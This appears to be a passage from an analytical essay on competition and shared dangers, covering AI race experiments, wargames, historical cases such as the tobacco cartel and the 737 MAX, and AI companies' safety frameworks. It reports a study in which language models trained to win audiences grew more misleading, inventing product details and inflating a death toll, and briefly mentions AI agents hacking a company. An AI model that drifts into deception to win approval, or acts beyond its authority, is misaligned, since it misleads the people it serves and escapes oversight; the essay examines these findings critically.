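Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, not only on the risks each developer faces. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every player had a rival and competed for the same prize. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, so people might have chosen it often even without a rival. The best support for their conclusion comes from the older contest experiments they review. People often took greater risks when the winner got more of the prize or when they were unlikely to win, although the effect depended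 on the details. Few of those contests involved repeated choices in which taking risks both sped up progress and made a setback more likely.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the same race. Seven models played the two-player version. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

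These averages combine different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. This strategy suits a model playing against a copy of itself, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones at the lowest risk and far less at the highest. An evolutionary model of the game also predicts a sharp change, from 98 per cent Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 per cent to 2 per cent at 90. The human players showed no such sharp change. As a group, they also used a much wider range of strategies than any of the AI models.

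A valid or sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understands the race, so Pham and colleagues tested comprehension separately, using Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37 per cent of the time, and updated that state correctly after a new move 22 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024 and was not one of the seven, so its mistakes don't show that newer models were confused.

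The wording also affected Qwen's choices, even when the game was identical. In one test, Pham and colleagues presented the race as several different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story changed how often Qwen chose Unsafe by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive in charge of their company was very cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Seven models, a slightly different set from the seven above, received the full range of descriptions. For these models, moving from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 points. The human players' own appetite for risk had almost no effect. Anyone who uses language models to simulate an AI race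 can therefore get nearly any level of recklessness by changing a sentence in the prompt.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with more than two companies.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Most of the formal models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but these races did not become steadily more dangerous as companies were added. This is a weak test, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, and each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races.

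### Trained to win an audience

Players in these races had nothing to disclose, because the game showed them each other's moves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied honesty more directly by training language models to win over an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and twenty simulated customers, voters or readers chose the version they preferred. Another language model played all twenty, with a different personality for each.

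El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of the contests.

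| Model and task | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, campaigns | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, campaigns | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, training made the model more misleading, despite instructions to stay truthful. The model invented a silicone watch case in one sales pitch and raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80 in one post. Its campaign statements became more populist, with more attacks on political enemies.

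The paper's abstract gives these increases in relative terms, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14 per cent, or three or four extra pitches out of 1,024. The largest increase was more substantial, with disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rising by 189 per cent, from about 17 posts to 49. Two of the abstract's three headline comparisons also pair a gain in popularity from one training run with an increase in deception from another.

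Competitive success and misleading content did not always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used age, education and income instead of personality, misleading sales pitches and populist statements still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not.

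Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. This doesn't show that dishonesty is profitable in a real market, where customers who receive a case made of the wrong material can return it and warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

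The study suggests how a company under competition could become less honest without anyone deciding to mislead. The training kept whatever the audience preferred, and a company could do the same by repeatedly testing its advertisements or public statements and keeping the most popular versions.

It is less clear that competition was responsible. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and the two messages that competed during training came from the same model. A monopolist could run the same procedure to persuade more people to buy its product. El and Zou also checked for false claims, not omissions. The untrained model's pitch for the watch case didn't mention the material, and they treat that as harmless. A company that left a serious danger out of its announcements could pass the same check.

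### Playing at governments and companies

Role-playing exercises can reproduce more of a real race, because the players can threaten each other, bargain and make agreements. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, usually has four teams, representing governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A session takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

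The creators drew lessons from 43 games that they and other facilitators ran over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. This fits the view that rivals can reach a bargain but have trouble keeping it. However, these lessons rest on the facilitators' experience of very different games, so they are a poor guide to how often real rivals would cooperate.

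A moderator's judgement can influence how players behave in a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That may be a sensible judgement, but another moderator could have decided that China would respond by offering a deal. Players who then become more cautious or more aggressive are reacting partly to the moderator's beliefs about international politics.

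The starting assumptions can matter just as much. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's worked example, has its own tabletop exercise. In one game, set up much like a scenario called "Plan A", the American government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another game, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities instead, the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AI won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States, which may explain part of the difference. Two games can't settle how effective a pause would be, and in both of them the set-up fixed in advance who would want one.

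RAND has published results from its own series of exercises, in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers a scenario called "Two Moonshots", and RAND has reported on four runs of another scenario. Nobody plays a rival government that could accept or reject an offer, so the exercises can't measure how often rivals would cooperate. The players also discuss options presented by their fictional staff. If the organisers leave a joint slowdown off the list, the players may be less likely to recommend one.

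People in these exercises may also act more boldly than they would in office, since a simulated catastrophe does them no harm, or they may be more cooperative, because many of them take part to learn about the dangers of an AI race. The exercises are useful for discovering moves and problems that a payoff table leaves out, but much less so for estimating how likely a real race is to end in agreement.

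### Switching competition on and off

None of these studies tests whether competition makes people keep quiet about a danger they share. A fairly simple experiment could. Each participant would run a company and receive private evidence of how dangerous a technology was. Participants would choose whether to show the others their evidence, then decide how fast to develop the technology. A disaster would cost everyone in the group their earnings.

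Every group would contain the same number of companies. In half of the groups, the company that went furthest would win a large prize. In the other half, each company would earn money for its own progress, whatever the others did, and the experimenter would set the payments so that the average company could earn as much as in the first half. Disclosure would cost the same in both, to represent the lawsuits and regulation that a company might face even without rivals. If people competing for the prize hid the evidence more often, competition would be the cause.

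The result is hard to predict, because the prize could also encourage openness. A participant in the race who finds that the danger is high has a reason to tell the others, because they might slow down. One who finds that it is low has a reason to hide this, because the others might develop faster and be more likely to win the prize. Anyone who reasoned like the buyers in Grossman's example would then take silence as a sign that the danger was low. In other groups, participants could receive evidence about a danger that affected only their own product, which would show whether people are more open about a shared danger than about a private one.

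Fernández Domingos and Han suggest related experiments on transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. Such experiments need not be expensive, since participants in their own study spent about 20 minutes on it and received £2 each, plus a bonus of up to £5.

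## Historical cases of rivals who knew of a shared danger

In historical cases the stakes were real, and the people involved left letters, minutes and memos that record what they knew and whom they told, although there is no control group as there would be in an experiment. Six cases are documented well enough to examine what the rivals knew, what they said to one another and the public, whether competition explains their silence or speed, and what changed their behaviour. Four went badly, but in the other two, rivals in the CFC and nuclear power industries brought a danger largely under control.

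### Niels Bohr and the secret of the bomb

In autumn 1943 the physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark, and British officials told him that Britain and the United States were building an atomic bomb. Bohr thought they should tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, before they used it. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944, in which he argued that a permanent threat to everyone could outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. He thought that preventing "a competition prepared in secrecy" would require great openness about industrial and military work, and that nations would accept this only in return for a guarantee of common security. In March 1945 he added that if the offer came after rivals had advanced programmes of their own, it might look like coercion.

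*Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) describes Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 as a disaster. Roosevelt seemed enthusiastic in August, but in September he and Churchill signed the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), which rejected the idea of informing the world and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill thought Bohr ought to be confined. The suspicion came mainly from a letter in which the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow, although Bohr had written his refusal with the help of the British secret service.

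This silence was clearly due in part to fear of helping a future rival. But Soviet spies had already penetrated the project, so the secrecy hid more from the American and British public than from Stalin. It is therefore hard to say what Bohr's plan would have achieved. Telling Stalin that the bomb existed would have given away very little, but it might not have earned much trust either, because his spies had already penetrated the project.

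### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima everyone knew about the danger of atomic weapons, but agreeing on limits was difficult. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, published a plan written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The authority would spread these facilities among several countries so that none would be at a severe disadvantage if the agreement collapsed.

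*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the proposal then changed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations in June, added swift punishments that no country could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first and the United States to give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It required every bomb to be destroyed within three months and left each country to punish violations under its own laws. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

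Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", as Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. One was the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other to attack. The two governments also seem to have wanted the bomb for its own sake. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show him approving a call for international inspection in November 1946, a month after a scientific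 adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without one. But Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

Many American officials believed the bomb protected Europe and gave them diplomatic power, and they expected to stay ahead. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

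It is therefore doubtful that this was a multipolar trap in 1946. Hockey players would vote for a helmet rule, but Stalin probably would not have accepted any enforceable ban, and the Americans would have accepted one only on terms that kept their monopoly until late in the process. Both sides might have chosen differently if they had foreseen the arsenals of 1959.

### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a state racing because it does not know how far behind it is. The United States believed it was behind because its intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force. In December 1957, soon after Sputnik, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength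 and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued that September, put the number at 10 to 25, which was still too high.

An internal review from 1968, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), explains why American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force. They could monitor Soviet missile tests, but they couldn't see the factories or most of the places where missiles might be stationed. They decided that launch sites might exist even though they had no evidence of them. According to a briefing note from early 1961, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon was too important to leave out. They did not know that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

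Rivalry encouraged both the Soviet Union and the United States to conceal what they knew about Soviet missiles. Nikita Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, but he could not use the photographs in public without admitting to the flights.

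There was also competition within the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, which helped its case for more missiles, and John F. Kennedy used those estimates in his presidential campaign. Politicians also made the gap look wider by comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build.

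The build-up continued after spy satellites corrected the estimate in 1961. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 656 launchers on submarines. He said planners had to assume a "worst plausible case", and that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Since much of the growth came after 1961, the false estimate can't be the whole explanation. Satellites can show how many missiles a rival has today, but not how many it will build over the next five years. Khrushchev's bluff also helped provoke an American build-up that the Soviet Union then spent most of the 1960s trying to match.

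### The cigarette companies' joint denial

On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for their industry's survival. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up a joint research committee to argue that nobody had proved the link. On 4 January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced* counts 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors. The sponsors expressed "deep concern" about the suspected link, promised to support research, and said they believed their products were not harmful.

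At least one sponsor, R. J. Reynolds, had evidence of the danger by February 1953. Claude Teague, a chemist at the company, had surveyed the published research for it and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

Competition was pushing the companies towards openness. Hill & Knowlton's notes from December 1953 record an industry researcher imagining what his company could do to its competitors if it were the first to make a cancer-free cigarette. During the 1950s several brands advertised their filters and low tar, which implied that other cigarettes were dangerous. The same pressure appears in Grossman's model, where the seller with the best product wants buyers to know it. The economist John Calfee argued in 1986 that these advertisements had helped inform smokers, and that federal regulators helped the industry by restricting such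 advertising.

The cigarette companies were therefore colluding to stay silent about the danger when they issued the joint statement. Competitors in a multipolar trap want a rule that would bind them all, but these companies spent decades fighting rules that would have made them warn smokers. A single company that owned every brand would have had even less reason to disclose the danger.

This cartel, like many others, broke up when its weakest member defected. Liggett, which had stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting, was by the 1990s the smallest of the major producers, and lawsuits threatened to ruin it. In 1997 it settled with 22 states, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and agreed to hand over internal documents. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the other leading companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public.

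### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a much more fuel-efficient version of its most popular airliner. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a model first certified in 1967. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

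The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It shows that people at Boeing knew of the danger years before the crashes. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2013 employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, and they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. Boeing later asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of pilots' training requirements. The FAA agreed, without knowing how powerful the system had become.

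Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to avoid requiring simulator training for the 737 MAX. Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new model without it, and this was one of Boeing's main selling points. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX needed simulator training. Managers also put countdown clocks in conference rooms to keep the project on schedule, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*.

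Competition therefore explains the hurry well, but the concealment only partly. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure as one of five factors in the committee's findings. The others include mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react and the use of Boeing employees to do certification work for the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they had no comparable records from Airbus, the other company in the rivalry. The danger was also specific to Boeing, since the A320neo had no MCAS. The scepticism Grossman expects of buyers could not protect the airlines here, because they had no reason to ask about software they had never heard of.

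Boeing changed its conduct only after the second crash. Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA let it fly again only after 20 months, with software that compared two sensors and with simulator training for pilots. The courts did much less than the regulators. Prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud in 2021, and WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims to reopen criminal case* (2026) traces the case through a settlement that Boeing broke, a guilty plea that a judge rejected, and a $1.1 billion deal in 2025. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the charge that November, although he said the deal did not secure the accountability needed for public safety.

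### The ozone layer and DuPont

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence, but promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed to endanger health by depleting ozone. It also researched substitutes, but cut back this work in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

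A company that stopped making CFCs alone would have lost business to its competitors. In September 1986 the American CFC industry's lobby group came out in favour of international limits, and DuPont followed within days. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, although nobody had yet proved the cause. American producers also feared that Congress or the courts would impose limits on them but not on their European competitors. DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

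Some European officials suspected that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted a treaty so it could sell them. Historians still disagree about how much profit motivated the company. Whatever its motive, DuPont asked for a rule that would also bind its rivals, as a firm in a multipolar trap should.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete ban, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty to a full ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

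The protocol also reduced what countries could gain by staying out. It restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, so the market left to non-members shrank as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made each country want to join if enough others did, as in a stag hunt. From 1990, richer members helped pay developing countries' costs.

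For the United States, though, the choice was easy from the start. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the American cuts would cost about $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, would bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government with those estimates should make the cuts whatever its rivals do. Competitive pressure was more of an obstacle for companies than for the United States, which led the negotiations.

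Cheating was possible, but it could be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that a very similar sequence had begun 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was running at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of both reactors, had warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.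 The commission blamed poor communication and unclear responsibility, with no sign that anyone had kept quiet to gain an advantage over a rival.

In December 1979 US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, visit each plant, compare it with the best in the industry and give it a grade. Operators report their accidents and near misses to INPO, which passes the lessons on to the other operators. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the chief executives met every year and saw how their plants ranked against one another.

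The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but it can embarrass the people who run it. In 1987, federal regulators shut down both reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. After the shutdown, it told the owner's board that the company's leaders were to blame, and the two most senior executives soon left.

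As Rees's title suggests, the companies accepted this because each believed, after Three Mile Island, that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also made all operators contribute to the damages if an accident at one plant exceeded its insurance, and their joint insurer considered INPO's grades when it set premiums. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close any plant.

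These companies had less to lose from openness than most rivals do, because in 1979 nearly all of them were regional monopolies and an operator that shared its mistakes did not lose customers to another company. The arrangement still survived when many electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety had not worsened at plants sold to owners who competed for customers, and that it may have improved on some measures.

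The operators are also much more open with each other than with the public. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. Operators may speak more frankly as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check INPO's work. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The damage had been growing for years without INPO or the regulator noticing.

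### What made escape possible

Neither the number of competitors nor the visibility of the harm separates these successes from the failures. Cooperation is often said to be easier among a few competitors, but two superpowers failed to agree on the atomic bomb, while dozens of electricity companies set up INPO. The superpowers failed even though the bomb's danger was plain after Hiroshima. Disasters did prompt action at Boeing and in the nuclear industry, but in both cases somebody already had the power to ground the planes or close the plants.

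The table compares three other conditions.

| Case | Acceptable alternative | Ability to check | Ability to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | None that both sides trusted | Very limited | None short of war |
| Missile gap | Fewer missiles, if the rival did the same | Poor until 1961 | None |
| Cigarettes, 1954 | None | Scientists could study smokers | Government, which waited |
| 737 MAX | More training or a new design, both costly | FAA, which relied on Boeing's staff | FAA and courts |
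| CFCs | Substitutes within a few years | Trade records and air samples | Trade restrictions |
| Nuclear plants | Safer operation of the same plants | Visits by other operators | Regulator, insurer and peers |

The two successes have all three. Having an alternative may matter most, because it determines whether rivals want the rule at all. DuPont could expect to stay in business by selling something else, and nuclear operators could go on selling electricity. Cigarette companies, however, had no safe product to sell, and neither superpower had another weapon it trusted to replace the bomb.

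This also explains why a shared reputation had opposite effects on cigarette makers and nuclear operators. Companies in each industry believed that their fortunes were linked. Nuclear operators policed one another because they could protect their common reputation by running their plants better, while cigarette companies worked together to cast doubt on the evidence because they had no other way to protect theirs.

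The Montreal Protocol was enforced through restrictions on trade, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) enforced its standards through embarrassment and insurance premiums. Neither needed a world government or any other single ruler, but both depended on government power. American producers asked for a treaty partly because they expected domestic regulation, and nuclear operators listened to INPO partly because the regulator could close them down. The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy had no comparable power behind them.

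### How far the lessons reach

These six cases are not a random sample, and they are too few to show how often rivals escape the trap. A crash or a lawsuit produces thousands of pages of evidence, while two companies that quietly delay a risky product may leave none, so rivals may hold back more often than anyone has recorded. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026, says that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and cites the 737 MAX as a clear precedent for self-regulation failing under competition. The successes are also a biased sample, because people who write about cooperation look for cases where it worked.

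With so few cases, several explanations fit equally well. The two successes had acceptable alternatives, ways to check compliance and ways to punish violations, but they also involved civilian industries in which nobody feared invasion. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the well-documented history of the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people formed their beliefs and made decisions, and putting less weight on the final result.

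They also list ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead AI development and already earn money from it. Nuclear tests and missile sites are easier to detect than software. The accidents people fear from AI are harder to picture than a destroyed city, although incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, have made some of the risk more visible. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did.

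The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes and revenue, which made CFCs easier to give up. DuPont's substitutes did nearly the same job as the chemicals they replaced, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. A frontier AI company has its whole business at stake, and its customers pay for the capabilities that may be dangerous. Restraint would be easier for these companies to accept if safer systems could do most of what their customers want.

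Nuclear weapons also stop adding much security once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. The superpowers could therefore eventually stop building more without losing much security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious stopping point of that kind for AI, so two equally matched rivals might each still have a reason to keep going.

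## What AI companies do about safety under competition

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company would do before building or releasing such a model. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the companies have rewritten them several times as competition grew. Some versions also cover what happens if a rival builds or releases a dangerous model without similar precautions.

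### Promises that depend on rivals

The table sets older wording beside newer wording from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models that pose "medium" risk or less after safeguards | April 2025: may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
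| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind, except in an extreme emergency | July 2026: "cannot commit" to following its own industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally" |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put a model on hold, or take other steps, if it becomes dangerous before protections are ready | February 2025: adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

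OpenAI's clause sets three conditions for lowering a safeguard in response to a rival. The company must judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak because, if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly more. The main protection is therefore the first condition, which is easiest to meet when a rival has already made the world much more dangerous and OpenAI would add only a little risk. If several companies each lowered their safeguards on this reasoning, their small additions could together create a large risk.

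Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in stages. The 2023 policy required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, and allowed it to loosen the policy substantially only in an emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The footnote was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The rewrite of 24 February 2026, which news reports described as the end of the pause pledge, removed a promise that had already depended on rivals' actions for more than a year.

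The current policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons, from stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, but it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, just as expectations alone can start a race in a stag hunt.

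Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe. In a close race with one careless rival, the situation a multipolar trap would create, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic is acting like a player in a stag hunt, and this approach works only if it can find out how careful its competitors are.

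Google DeepMind reasons that some protections do little good unless everybody adopts them. For instance, guarding a model against theft achieves less if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. The company set no conditions like OpenAI's for acting on this reasoning.

All three companies have said in writing that their precautions may depend on what others do, and Anthropic has told the press the same. Firstpost quotes its explanation that the 2026 rewrite reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". These statements are good evidence of how the companies justify themselves but weaker evidence of their motives, since a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons would also prefer to blame its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz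 writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it simply broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI companies at all.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new safety framework came out shortly after these reports. The framework relies on automated tests that suit more frequent releases, with slower expert studies to check them. Automated testing can fit as many checks into fewer days, but it covers dangers that people have already thought of, and experts need time to find others. METR, which tested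 OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month, also said it had relatively little time.

Other companies released models before publishing any account of their safety.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
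| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Competition is a weaker explanation for these cases than it appears. A company that has finished its tests can publish the results without delaying the release, so a missing report suggests that the tests were incomplete or that the company didn't make the report a priority. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same rivals and usually published reports on their main models on the day of release.

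In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had drawn good reviews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", and the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week, and that the work had taken many months. The release was hurried, but OpenAI published a safety report with the model, and there is no clear evidence that it skipped a precaution.

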